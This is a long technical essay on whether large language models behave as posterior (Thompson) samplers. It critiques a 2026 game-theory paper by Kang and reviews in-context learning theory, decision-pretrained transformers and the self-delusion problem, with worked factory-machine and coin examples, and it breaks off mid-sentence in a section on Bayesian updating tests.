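# Posterior sampling as the natural decision procedure of large language models

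## The claim and the decision theory behind it

Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, is a rule for making decisions under uncertainty. An agent that follows it assigns a probability to each hypothesis about its situation, draws one hypothesis at random according to those probabilities, and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. William R. Thompson published the idea in 1933. Under the textbook standard for rational choice, the agent instead picks the action with the highest average payoff across all the hypotheses, weighted by probability. Enoch Hyunwook Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, argues that large language models are closer to Thompson's rule than to the textbook one.

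### Two ways to use the same beliefs

Suppose a factory machine is either sound or faulty. A sound machine spoils one part in ten and a faulty one spoils six in ten. Before seeing any parts, the operator gives "faulty" a probability of 10% and "sound" 90%. These starting probabilities are the prior.

The first part comes out spoiled. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, which gives 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for "faulty" and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for "sound". Rescaling these to add up to one gives the posterior, which is 40% for "faulty" and 60% for "sound". The posterior predictive is the forecast for the next part, averaged over both hypotheses with the posterior probabilities as weights. The probability that the next part is also spoiled is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30.

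The operator can let the machine run or stop it for repair. Running has a utility of 1 if the machine is sound and 0 if it is faulty, while stopping has a utility of 0.7 either way. An action's expected utility is the average of its utilities under each hypothesis, weighted by the posterior. This gives 0.6 for running and 0.7 for stopping, so the exact Bayesian best response is to stop every time, even though the machine is probably sound.

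A posterior sampler with the same beliefs draws "sound" 60% of the time and lets the machine run. The other 40% of the time it draws "faulty" and stops the machine. On average it earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.64, which is 0.06 less than the best response.

The loss is small here, but the two rules also respond differently to changes in the payoffs. If the payoff for stopping falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the maximiser switches from always stopping to always running, because running has an expected payoff of 0.6. The sampler still runs the machine 60% of the time, because running is still best if the machine is sound and stopping is still best if it is faulty. Posterior sampling takes into account which action is best under each hypothesis, but not how much better it is. An experimenter who can vary the payoffs can therefore tell the two rules apart without looking inside the agent.

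Two other kinds of agent are easy to confuse with a posterior sampler. A noisy maximiser usually chooses the action with the higher expected utility but sometimes chooses the other, and does so more often when the values are close. Its choices are also random, but their frequencies change with the payoffs: it would run the machine less than half the time when stopping pays 0.7 and more than half the time when stopping pays 0.5. A greedy agent always acts on the most probable hypothesis, so it runs the machine every time in both cases.

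Sampling a hypothesis is different from sampling an observation. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with two coins. One is fair. The other lands on the same side at every toss, but nobody knows yet which side. The forecast for the next toss is 50% heads for both coins, but one toss reveals how the second coin will always land and adds nothing to what is known about the fair coin. The one-step posterior predictive alone therefore cannot show how much an agent has left to learn, and an agent that imagines one next outcome and acts on it is not following the procedure Thompson described.

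### What a language model samples

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A program then draws one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model as a function from a prompt to a probability distribution over possible outputs, and a response as a sample from that distribution.

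Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. The program divides every score by the temperature T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. At T = 1, the draw follows the model's own probabilities. If those are 60% for the token "sound" and 40% for "faulty", then T = 0.5 turns them into about 69% and 31%, T = 2 into about 55% and 45%, and as T approaches zero the program picks "sound" every time. So even a model whose probabilities matched the correct posterior exactly would sample from that posterior only at T = 1. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, complicate this further because randomness enters at every token, and the probability of a final answer is a sum over all the chains of reasoning that could have led to it.

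In-context learning is a model's adaptation to the material in its prompt, with no change to the network's weights. If the prompt lists good and spoiled parts, for example, the model's probabilities for the next part shift with the list. Several researchers interpret this as implicit Bayesian inference, with the prompt as the data and the model's prediction as the posterior predictive. Kang relies on that interpretation for the part of the claim about belief. The part about action needs further support, because a model could forecast spoiled parts perfectly and still choose badly, or choose well by a rule other than posterior sampling.

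### When the unknown is another player

Kang studies games, in which players are uncertain about what the others will do. In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice every round. In Kang's version, they choose simultaneously and then see what everyone did. Play continues forever, and each player values later payoffs less than earlier ones. A strategy differs from a single move, such as "cooperate", because it sets the probabilities of the player's next actions after every possible history of play. One example is "cooperate in the first round, then copy the other player's last move".

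A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player could gain by switching strategies while the others kept theirs. In an approximate Nash equilibrium, a player could gain only a small amount by switching.

The prisoner's dilemma shows why the difference between moves and strategies matters. In a single round, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, though both would earn more if both cooperated. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium when the game is played once. When it is played repeatedly by people who care enough about the future, there are other equilibria, because a strategy that retaliates lowers a defector's later payoffs. An agent that predicts only its opponent's next move misses this effect. The useful hypotheses are about the opponent's whole strategy. A posterior sampler draws one of these hypotheses and plays a best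 response to it, a procedure Kang calls posterior-sampling best response (PS-BR).

### Kang's claim

Kang, of the University of Washington's Foster School of Business, posted the paper in March 2026 and revised it in April. It starts from a classical line of work in economics. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and play exact best responses to those beliefs end up close to Nash equilibrium, provided their priors do not rule out what actually happens. Kang wanted a similar guarantee for off-the-shelf AI agents that trade or set prices against one another, without requiring every developer to give its models the same special training.

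The requirement of exact best responses was an obstacle because language-model agents, in Kang's words, "are not expected-utility maximizers" but "behave more naturally as stochastic posterior samplers". The paper proves that such samplers can still approach equilibrium, under conditions on their beliefs and on the game.

Part of the case for posterior sampling is an argument from decoding. At any temperature above zero, a language model's output is a random draw, so the model implements a distribution over choices, where a maximiser would settle on the best one. This gives little support for posterior sampling in particular, because a noisy maximiser and an agent that flips a coin also implement distributions over choices.

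The argument also shifts between two senses of "posterior". In one passage, Kang describes models as sampling an output from "their posterior belief over the output space". In the formal definition of PS-BR, the agent samples a hypothesis about its opponent and then computes a best response to it. Any language model run at temperature 1 fits the first description if we call its output distribution a posterior. The second is a claim about how choices depend on beliefs, and it could easily be false.

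Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, offer a definition that helps to separate the two. For a finite list of hypotheses, an agent behaves as a posterior sampler if its choice probabilities always satisfy

P(action | record) = Σ P(hypothesis | record) × K(action | hypothesis),

where the sum runs over the hypotheses, the posterior comes from one fixed prior by Bayes' rule, and K gives the probability of each action under each hypothesis. K may not depend on the record of past events. Nor does the agent have to store a posterior anywhere; only its behaviour counts.

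If K always picks the best action for the hypothesis, the formula describes Thompson sampling. If K describes how some demonstrator would behave, the formula describes what Chen and colleagues call Bayesian imitation. Suppose experienced operators always stop a machine they know is faulty, and out of caution also stop 10% of the machines they know are sound. A model that imitated them would run the factory machine 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of the time. It would be a posterior sampler in the broad sense, but it would not always choose the best action for the hypothesis it sampled. Bayesian imitation seems at least as natural a guess as Thompson sampling for a model that learned from human writing.

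Under this definition, one set of choice frequencies cannot confirm the claim, because some prior and some K will fit any single case. The claim has content because it requires the same prior and the same K to fit different records.

### Three readings

Kang's sentence can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

As a description, the claim is that current models behave as posterior samplers when given a decision problem with no instructions about method. This is the boldest version and the easiest to test. It would gain support if models updated their probabilities by Bayes' rule, chose each action about as often as the posterior probability that it is best, and kept to those frequencies when the experimenter changed how much better the best action is under each hypothesis, but not which action is best. It would lose support if choices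 switched where the expected utilities cross, if choice frequencies varied smoothly with the payoffs, if models always chose the best action under the most likely hypothesis, or if choices changed when the same evidence arrived in a different order.

The negative half of the description, that models do not maximise expected utility, needs separate evidence, and Kang cites two papers. According to Kang, one of them, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), found that models' choices between risky options departed greatly from expected-utility maximisation and looked more like noisy sampling. Noisy sampling is compatible with the claim but is far from enough to establish it.

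In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and then, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. The decisions carried information about the true diagnosis that the stated probabilities left out, so the choices did not depend on the stated probabilities alone. But the discrepancies were small for the strongest models. The test also compared models with a broad class of "near-rational" agents, which includes noisy maximisers as well as strict ones. In a problem with two hypotheses and two actions, like the factory example, an agent that sampled from its posterior would pass the same test. The result is therefore evidence about whether models report their beliefs faithfully, but it provides little evidence about whether they sample or maximise.

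Other work is evidence against a flat denial. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models deciding whether to take on paid tasks made approximately rational decisions, given their own reported chances of success. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that attributing beliefs to highly capable models is a useful way to predict what they will do in settings that include kidney-disease screening and the bluffing game Werewolf.

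The claim can also be a theoretical result about a model that learned perfectly from the right data. The main example is the decision-pretrained transformer (DPT), a network that sees records of past actions and rewards from many tasks and learns to predict the best action in each. With a sufficiently expressive network and unlimited data, it would carry out posterior sampling. No experiment on a finite model can refute such a theorem, but the theorem may not apply in practice, for two reasons. General-purpose language models learn mostly from text, in which nobody has labelled the best action, and real networks may stay far from the ideal even with the right labels.

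Chen and colleagues tested that last possibility by training DPT and two variants on bandit problems, which are repeated choices among options with unknown average rewards. The trained networks consistently violated conditions that any posterior sampler must meet, even when they collected about as much reward as Thompson sampling. Matching Thompson sampling's reward is therefore weak evidence that an agent uses posterior sampling.

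Finally, the claim can be read as a design proposal. A scaffold is a program that calls language models in a fixed order and passes the output of one call to the next, and an engineer can write one that carries out the steps of posterior sampling. This works if the model draws hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probability and the action is the best one for the hypothesis drawn. It fails if the draws concentrate too heavily on one hypothesis or the planning is poor. A working scaffold shows that models can perform the individual steps, but not that a model would combine them without the scaffold.

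Kang's own experiments belong to this last category. They run one open model, Qwen 3.5-27B, under three decision rules: the base model, a prompt that has the model predict the opponent's next move and then choose its own, and PS-BR. In PS-BR, the model is given a finite menu of opponent strategies and names one, at temperature 1. The procedure then plays out candidate plans against that strategy and selects the plan with the highest value. If the base model did this unaided, it would behave like the PS-BR agent, and there would be little point in comparing them. Kang does write that reasoning models "naturally" infer the situation first and then respond to it, which is closer to describing what models do unaided. The convergence theorem doesn't depend on that claim, because it covers any agent that follows the rule and meets the assumptions, whether it does so naturally or is built to.

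### Where the claim comes from

Kang relies on two sources for the positive half of the description, that models do sample from a posterior. Kang reports that the more prominent one, *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025), argues "that LLMs naturally implement posterior sampling", but the paper argues for something quite different.

Arumugam and Griffiths start from Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning (RL), an algorithm that Malcolm Strens published in 2000, which applies Thompson's rule to tasks that take several steps. They implement it with three language-model roles. One model draws a plausible hypothesis about the environment, a second acts as if the hypothesis were true, and a third revises a written summary of what the agent knows and does not know. In the abstract, they describe using the models to "explicitly implement"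 an existing algorithm, in contrast to attempts to coax models into "implicitly imitating" one. On a slide for their 2026 conference presentation, they summarize the design as "An old RL algorithm implemented by LLMs" and contrast it with models that implement a new algorithm of their own.

The full text is consistent with the abstract. Arumugam and Griffiths never argue that models sample from a posterior of their own accord, and several passages suggest the opposite. They report that leaving a model "to its own devices" to work out how to explore was not enough in their experiments, even in simple language tasks. They caution in a footnote that the written summary they call a posterior is not a posterior in the statistical sense. Liu and colleagues, including Arumugam and Griffiths, later described the same summary as a compromise that gives up statistical rigour for tractability, and presented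 the three-role agent as a template for designers to copy.

In a bandit problem with five options, Arumugam and Griffiths varied the temperature of the model whose only job was to draw a hypothesis. At temperature 1, many trials showed "greedy-like" behaviour, in which the draw favoured whichever option had produced the most successes so far. Exploration resembled Thompson sampling only after they raised the temperature above 1. This is especially awkward for the description because Kang takes a model's draws at temperature 1 to be draws from its posterior, and this model did not spread its draws widely enough even under explicit instructions to sample. However, they ran only 20 trials per setting and used GPT-4o, which has long been surpassed, so newer models may well draw differently.

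In an appendix on related work, Arumugam and Griffiths come closest to making the statement that Kang attributes to them. They mention that Fränken and colleagues (2023) had suggested an implicit link to posterior sampling in meta-prompting, a technique in which an agent gradually writes what it has learned into its own instructions. They do not pursue the idea because they are concerned only with implementing posterior sampling explicitly. They also discuss there the view that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference, and object that an agent cannot flexibly use such implicit knowledge to guide its exploration.

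Kang's second source, the paper with the two coins, also describes a construction. Cai and colleagues start with a model that predicts the next outcome. Their program has the model generate all the outcomes the agent has not yet seen, each conditioned on the ones before. It then treats the completed record as a draw from the posterior and picks the action that looks best in it. If the predictor is accurate, this is a valid way to do Thompson sampling without listing hypotheses.

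They also warn against the shortcut of drawing a single next outcome and acting on it. An agent that does so can suffer linear regret, meaning that its losses relative to the best option grow at a steady rate because it never learns enough to stop making them. An ordinary model answering a prompt does not generate the whole unseen future and then optimise against it, so these two papers give no support for expecting posterior sampling from an unaided model. The best remaining reason to expect it is that such models learn by prediction.

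## Why training to predict could produce posterior sampling

### The forecast with the lowest log loss

A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, which adjusts the network's weights to predict each token in a huge body of text from the tokens before it. The usual measure of error is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The loss is zero when that probability is 100% and rises without limit as the probability approaches zero.

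Suppose the next outcome follows the distribution p and the model forecasts q. The expected log loss is

−Σ p(x) log q(x) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

H(p), the entropy of p, is uncertainty that no forecast can remove. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the forecast q is from p and equals zero only when q = p. A model therefore minimises its log loss by forecasting the true frequencies.

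If the data come from a mixture of tasks, those frequencies are the posterior predictive. Among factory machines whose first part came out spoiled, 40% are faulty and 60% are sound, as before, and 30% of their next parts will be spoiled. A forecast of 30% has an average log loss of 0.611, using natural logarithms. A forecaster who assumes the more likely hypothesis, that the machine is sound, says 10% and has a loss of 0.765. One who draws a hypothesis at random from the posterior and forecasts as if it were true says 10% or 60% and has an average loss of 0.777.

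Log loss penalises a model for sampling one hypothesis and forecasting from it alone, so training favours averaging over hypotheses. Any sampling happens afterwards, when a program draws an output from the forecast. Whether that draw amounts to posterior sampling depends on what the model has learned to forecast.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used this idea to explain in-context learning. In their account of pretraining data, every document has a hidden concept, such as the pattern of a short biography, which tends to run from a name to a nationality to an occupation. The concept sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random among unseen states and emits a token from each. To predict such documents well, a network has to infer the concept from the text so far. A prompt that pairs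 Albert Einstein with "German" and Mahatma Gandhi with "Indian", and then names Marie Curie, is evidence about the concept. The ideal forecast is

P(output | prompt) = Σ P(concept | prompt) × P(output | concept, prompt),

where the sum runs over concepts.

Real biographies do not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the prompt is an improbable piece of text. Xie and colleagues proved that the network's predictions still approach the best possible predictions as examples accumulate, provided each example carries enough information about the concept to outweigh the unnatural transitions between examples. Under that condition, the likelihood of every wrong concept relative to the right one shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. The proof assumes that the network has learned the pretraining distribution exactly and that the right concept has a positive prior probability.

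The theorem concerns the limit in which the posterior has settled on one concept. A posterior sampler, a greedy agent and a maximiser all behave alike in that limit, so the theorem does not show which of them a model resembles while it is still unsure. In the paper's experiments on a small artificial dataset, larger networks learned better from their prompts than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss. The theory does not explain this result, which shows that a network's average log loss does not determine how it will use a prompt.

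Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, asked how close a network gets with a finite amount of training. In their setting, each prompt lists inputs and noisy outputs of an unknown function, and the network predicts the function's value at a new input. They split the expected error into two parts:

error = Bayes gap + posterior variance.

The Bayes gap is the network's distance from the ideal Bayesian prediction. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that even the ideal predictor has left, and only more examples in the prompt can reduce it. For a simplified transformer, they showed that the gap is at most of the order of

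m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N,

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here N is the number of training prompts, p their length, m the number of features the network computes, d the dimension of each example, and α a measure of how smoothly the ideal prediction changes with the prompt. More features allow a closer approximation but need more data to learn. If the unknown function may belong to any of several families, the ideal predictor identifies the right family exponentially fast as examples arrive. In experiments with a standard GPT-2 architecture and a mixture of linear and non-linear functions, a well-trained network closely tracked the exact Bayesian answer.

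Kang cites both papers in support of treating language models as Bayesian learners. The papers make this plausible for forecasts, but Wakayama and Suzuki assume that the order of the examples carries no information, and their simplified transformer just averages over them. This fits games poorly, because a defection after a betrayal means something different from one before it. Wakayama and Suzuki also measure squared error, and the posterior mean minimizes its expected value. For a coin that lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with both equally likely, the mean is 50%, which matches neither hypothesis. A network that outputs only this number has learned something useful, but it doesn't provide a distribution over hypotheses to sample from.

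### Predicting the best action

The argument extends to Thompson sampling if the network is trained to predict optimal actions. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) introduced the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. To make each training example, they drew a task at random, generated a record of actions and rewards in that task, and attached the task's optimal action as a label. The network receives the record but not the task, and is trained to predict the label by minimizing log loss.

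By the same reasoning as before, the ideal forecast gives each label its true frequency among the tasks that could have produced the record:

M(action | record) = P(action is optimal | record).

If a program samples an action from M at temperature 1, it chooses each action with probability equal to the posterior probability that the action is best. This is Thompson sampling, although nobody wrote code to compute a posterior or sample a hypothesis.

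Of 10,000 machines in the factory whose first part was spoiled, about 6,000 are sound and labelled "run", and 4,000 are faulty and labelled "stop". The network learns to output "run" 60% of the time for these machines. Changing the payoff for stopping from 0.7 to 0.5 has no effect on this, because the labels stay the same. A network trained on the same machines to maximise its average payoff would learn to stop every time when the payoff for stopping is 0.7. In this case, therefore, the insensitivity to payoffs that distinguishes a posterior sampler comes from the training objective.

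Lee and colleagues proved a more general result for tasks that take several steps. Under four assumptions, the trained network produces each sequence of states and actions with exactly the same probability as a posterior sampler whose prior is the distribution of training tasks. This holds for any record and task.

- The network fits the training distribution exactly. It approaches this with unlimited data, if training finds the weights with the lowest loss.
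- The training records and states cover every situation the network will meet, so that all the relevant conditional probabilities exist.
- The records are "compliant", meaning that whoever or whatever chose the actions in them knew only the record so far. Random choices pass this test, and so do ordinary learning algorithms. A demonstrator who already knows the task fails it.
- In tasks with several steps, the network also sees the states it has visited in the current episode and the actions it took there, and its training data include matching sequences with optimal actions.

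The last assumption can be explained with a corridor that has a prize at one end, and no clue as to which. A posterior sampler draws "left" and walks left until the episode is over. A network that makes a fresh draw at every step would move back and forth near the middle. But if it treats its first step to the left as the step of someone who knew where the prize was, it will predict another step to the left, and so keep to one hypothesis. When the episode ends, the walk joins the ordinary record, in which only rewards and movements count as evidence. In their multi-step experiments, Lee and colleagues used a simpler version without this extra history, which they acknowledge differs from true posterior sampling.

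The decoding method also matters. The DPT sampled actions when it had to explore a new task, but took the most probable action when it had only a fixed record to work from. In the factory, the most probable label is "run", although stopping has the higher expected payoff at 0.7. Setting the temperature to zero therefore makes a DPT always pick the action most likely to be best, however little it gains by being right or loses by being wrong, whereas an exact Bayesian maximiser would take those gains and losses into account.

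*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes a trained DPT as implicitly constructing a posterior over tasks, sampling a task, and following the optimal policy for that task. This description is helpful, but the theorem shows only that the DPT's behaviour matches that of posterior sampling. In a bandit problem, the only random step is drawing an action from the network's output.

Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, show how much depends on the labels. In their framework an "expert" supplies the actions that the network learns to predict, and the expert may know things that the network does not. They proved that the trained network imitates the expert's action probabilities, averaged over what the network cannot see:

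target(action | past) = E[expert(action | task, full record) | past].

The proof assumes that the class of networks can represent this target. The remaining error depends on the size of that class and on how much the expert's behaviour differs from that of the algorithm that collected the records. The network learns Thompson sampling if the expert knows the best action in every task. If the expert is instead a learning algorithm that favours options it is still uncertain about, the network learns to do the same.

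Lin and colleagues also showed by construction that a transformer can approximate Thompson sampling in bandits whose rewards depend linearly on known features. They gave similar constructions for two other algorithms, which explore by using optimistic estimates for options they have not tried. So the architecture allows posterior sampling but does not by itself make it likely. Chen and colleagues tested trained DPTs and found that a real network can fall well short of the ideal even with the right labels.

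### One outcome or a long run of them

Ordinary text rarely carries such labels, but a model that predicts outcomes can still yield posterior samples if it predicts a long way ahead.

Suppose the coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with both rates equally likely at the start. An ideal predictor gives heads a probability of 50%. If a program samples one flip from this forecast and gets heads, it hasn't sampled a hypothesis about the coin, because the coin can land heads at either rate.

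Suppose the program adds each generated flip to the record before generating the next, and the first is heads. Heads is four times as likely from the 80% coin as from the 20% coin, so the ideal predictor's probability for the 80% coin is now 80%, and its forecast for heads rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. A second generated head raises the forecast to about 76%. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% coin by four, and every tail divides them by four, so each run eventually settles near one coin's frequency. After a thousand flips, the share of heads will be close to 80% in half of all runs and close to 20% in the other half, so the long-run frequency is a draw from the prior. If the program starts from one real head, about 80% of runs settle near 80% heads, and the frequency is then a draw from the posterior.

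This is why Cai and colleagues can treat a completed record, a table with a row for each action and a column for each time step, as a posterior sample. If the predictor is exact, the table is a draw from the posterior by the chain rule of probability, so the agent chooses each action with the posterior probability that it is the best over the whole period. After each decision, the program discards the generated entries and starts again from the real outcomes.

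They also proved what happens when the predictor is only approximately right. On average, the divergence between the generated tables and the true posterior is at most

number of actions × (the model's log loss − the lowest possible log loss).

The bound assumes that the outcomes of one action carry no information about another and that the order of outcomes does not matter. It holds whatever policy the agent used to collect its data, which is surprising, because an agent that acts on a mistaken forecast might never gather the evidence to correct it. But the bound is an average over tasks drawn from the training distribution, so it may not hold on an unusual task.

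In an artificial test with ten actions, Cai and colleagues generated 500 outcomes per action for each decision. Their agent did nearly as well as Thompson sampling with the true prior, and its uncertainty intervals contained the true averages about as often as they should. They then applied the method to about 11,000 news articles, using a small language model that read the headlines to help predict clicks. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to decisions in which each round brings new information, such as a different reader. The program uses the completed data to fit a rule for choosing actions, then applies the rule to the current case. Engineers can limit the rule, for example to keep it fair or within a budget.

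Posterior sampling results from acting on one completed table at a time, but an agent could use the tables in other ways. A program could generate a thousand tables, average each action's reward over all of them, and pick the action with the highest average, which would be the exact Bayesian best response for a single decision. Cai and colleagues describe another variant that ranks actions by a high quantile of their simulated rewards.

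An ordinary answer involves no such completion, so it does not fit Kang's description of text generation as "sampling-based decision-making from the induced posterior". *Position* (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, 2026), which argues for Bayesian methods in the software that coordinates AI agents, adds that a model's uncertainty about tokens can differ from its uncertainty about the task. A model may be nearly certain that its next word is "The" while being entirely uncertain whether the machine is faulty. It may also spread its probability over "faulty", "broken" and "defective" even when it has little uncertainty about what is wrong.

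Kang's own procedure avoids some of this because it asks the model to name a strategy from a menu, so the output is a hypothesis. One draw would be enough if the probabilities of the names matched the posterior. Training with log loss would make them match if the names in the training texts were those of the true strategies and appeared with the right frequencies. In practice, the names reflect what each text's writer thought the strategy was.

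### Text as a record of what people did

When the formula of Lin and colleagues is applied to human text, the expert is the people who wrote the text. A perfect predictor would average over whatever they knew or wanted that the prompt does not reveal.

Suppose a model learns from the logbooks of factory operators. If the operators could see inside their machines, a perfect predictor would write "run" 60% of the time after one spoiled part, as a DPT does. If they instead knew no more than the model and always took the action with the higher expected payoff, they would all stop when stopping is worth 0.7. The perfect predictor would then stop every time, having learned the exact Bayesian best response by imitation. If half of these operators worked in factories where stopping is worth 0.7 and half where it is worth 0.5, and the prompt did not include this value, the predictor would stop half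 the time. This randomness would reflect uncertainty about the operator, not about the machine.

Training to predict therefore leads to Thompson sampling when the writers knew the answer and the model does not. When the writers were as ignorant as the model, it copies whatever they did, wise or foolish. Both kinds of text are common. Answer keys and accounts written with hindsight come from people who knew the answer, while forum posts asking for advice and most records of business decisions do not. The log-loss argument gives no reason to think that text from informed writers dominates when a model has to act.

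The writers' aims may also differ from the agent's. A model that bargains for a client should serve that client, but the best prediction of a bargaining transcript includes the concessions of people who were tired or anxious to be liked. Lee and colleagues found that their method worked about as well when they replaced the optimal actions in the training labels with the actions of agents trained by reinforcement learning. But each of those agents had practised its own task for a thousand episodes, so its actions were a much better guide than the average author's. Lee and colleagues leave open what their findings imply for models trained to follow instructions.

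A deployed model does not sample from its pretraining distribution in any case, and temperature alone can break the coin construction. At T = 0.5, a forecast of 80% heads becomes 94%, so a long generated run settles near 94% heads or 94% tails, which matches neither coin. Temperature also changes how often runs settle on each side. After one real head, about 90% of runs settle on heads, although the posterior probability of the heads-biased coin is 80%.

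Reinforcement learning changes the distribution more thoroughly. Developers commonly reward a model for good outputs and penalise it for moving too far from its earlier probabilities. The ideal result of such training is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(expected reward / β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model starts as a perfect posterior sampler in the factory, stopping 40% of the time, and β is 0.1. If stopping pays 0.7, training raises its frequency to 64%. If stopping pays 0.5, the frequency drops to 20%. The model's choices now vary smoothly with the payoffs, and it has become a noisy maximiser. How far this describes any actual model depends on what its developers rewarded, but a pretraining argument on its own cannot establish how a model behaves after such training.

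### When a model takes its own actions as evidence

A further problem would remain even if the text came from ideal experts and nobody altered the distribution afterwards. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows which is which always opens the one with the prize. A model learns from recordings of the expert. When a recording shows the expert opening box 1, the model correctly infers that the prize is there.

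Now the model has to choose a box itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it gives each box a probability of 50% and draws one at random, say box 1. So far, this is Thompson sampling. But the model then conditions on its own choice as it would on the expert's, and its probability that the prize is in box 1 rises to 100%, even though it chose the box at random. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

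The error lies in one factor of Bayes' rule. Write θ for the hidden state of the world, a for the action and o for the outcome. After watching the expert, the right posterior is

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The factor P(a | θ) belongs there because the expert's choice depended on θ. The agent's choice did not, so for its own actions the posterior should be

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

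The notation do(a), from causal inference, marks an action that the agent set itself, which removes any influence of the hidden state on the choice. An agent can therefore learn from the effects of its actions but not from the fact that it took them.

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun had earlier turned this into a recipe for acting, the Bayesian control rule. At each step, the agent draws its next action from

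P(next action | do(own past actions), past observations).

An agent can imitate an expert by sampling θ from the corrected posterior and then acting as the expert would if θ were true. This is a form of Thompson sampling, and under broad conditions the agent's behaviour converges to the expert's. The agent also inherits the expert's faults, so if the expert picks the best option only 60% of the time, the agent will too.

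Ortega and colleagues show the difference in a bandit with five options. The best option pays off 75% of the time and the others 25%, while the expert chooses the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. They ran each agent three times, for twenty rounds per run. The agent that treated its own actions as evidence got stuck on a poor option in two of its three runs. In one of those, it chose option 3 in nineteen rounds, although that option rarely paid off. The agent that followed the control rule tried several options and was mostly choosing the best one by the end of every run.

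Six short runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic shows why the trap is hard to escape. An expert is six times as likely to choose an option if it is the best one (60% against 10%), and an option is three times as likely to fail if it is not the best one (75% against 25%). A deluded agent treats its own choice as if an expert had made it, so when it tries an option and fails, it multiplies the odds that the option is best by 6 and divides them by 3, which doubles them.

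The same thing can happen in text. When a person writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu, the sentence is evidence that they are, because people usually know such things. If a model generates the sentence by chance and then reads it back as part of its prompt, the sentence is not evidence, but the model treats it as evidence because it learned to predict human text. Ortega and colleagues point out that the damage is small when other observations make the hidden state clear, and worst when those observations are ambiguous and the agent cannot gather more.

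More recordings of experts would not solve the problem. They argue that the agent needs training in which it acts first and the expert then reveals what the right action would have been, so that the record contains the agent's own choices, made without the expert's knowledge. DPT training comes close to this, because its compliance assumption keeps informed choices out of the record and the expert's knowledge enters only through the label. When Lee and colleagues trained a second network on records that included expert demonstrations, it learned to lean towards options that were chosen often in the record, which helped when experts had produced the new records too.

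Ordinary pretraining text is full of informed choices, so it violates the theorem's assumption. Today's chat models are partly protected because special markers separate their own turns from the user's, so the network has the information it needs to treat the two differently. Reinforcement learning on its own conversations could teach it to use these markers that way, but predicting human text correctly does not require it to.

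A transcript of a repeated game contains both players' moves. Human players tend to cooperate with partners they have reason to trust, so a model that read its own cooperative moves as a person's might conclude that its opponent was trustworthy before the opponent had done anything to show it. Kang's formal definition rules this out because the posterior concerns only the opponent's strategy, and the probabilities of the agent's own moves cancel out of Bayes' rule. A language model that reads the transcript and names the opponent's strategy has to avoid treating its own choice of moves as evidence about that strategy.

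## Tests of whether models update as Bayes' rule requires

A posterior sampler draws from a probability distribution that follows from some prior by Bayes' rule. Researchers cannot look up a trained network's prior, but Bayes' rule limits how an agent's probabilities can differ between records of observations, whatever its prior. They can therefore test whether a model's outputs stay within those limits.

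### Two conditions that hold for every prior

A sufficient statistic is a summary of the data that contains everything relevant to the posterior. For the factory machine, it is the number of parts made and the number spoiled. Suppose the machine makes three parts and spoils one of them. Whatever the order of the parts, the probability of this record is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096 if the machine is faulty and 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 if it is sound. With the original prior of 10% for "faulty", the posterior is therefore 11.6% whether the spoiled part came first or last.

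The same reasoning applies to rewards that vary continuously. If an option pays an unknown average μ plus normal noise with a known variance σ², the likelihood of n rewards depends on μ only through the factor

exp[(μ × total reward − n × μ²/2) / σ²].

The number of rewards and their total are therefore sufficient statistics for μ. Rewards of 0.4 and 0.6 must leave an agent with the same beliefs about μ as rewards of 0.1 and 0.9. A posterior sampler's choice probabilities depend on the record only through the posterior, so they must also be the same in both cases.

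The martingale property requires a Bayesian's expected future belief to equal its present belief. After one spoiled part, the operator's probability for "faulty" is 40% and the forecast for the next part is 30% spoiled. Another spoiled part would raise the 40% to 80%, and a good part would lower it to 22.9%. Weighted by the forecast, these average 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.229 = 0.40. In general,

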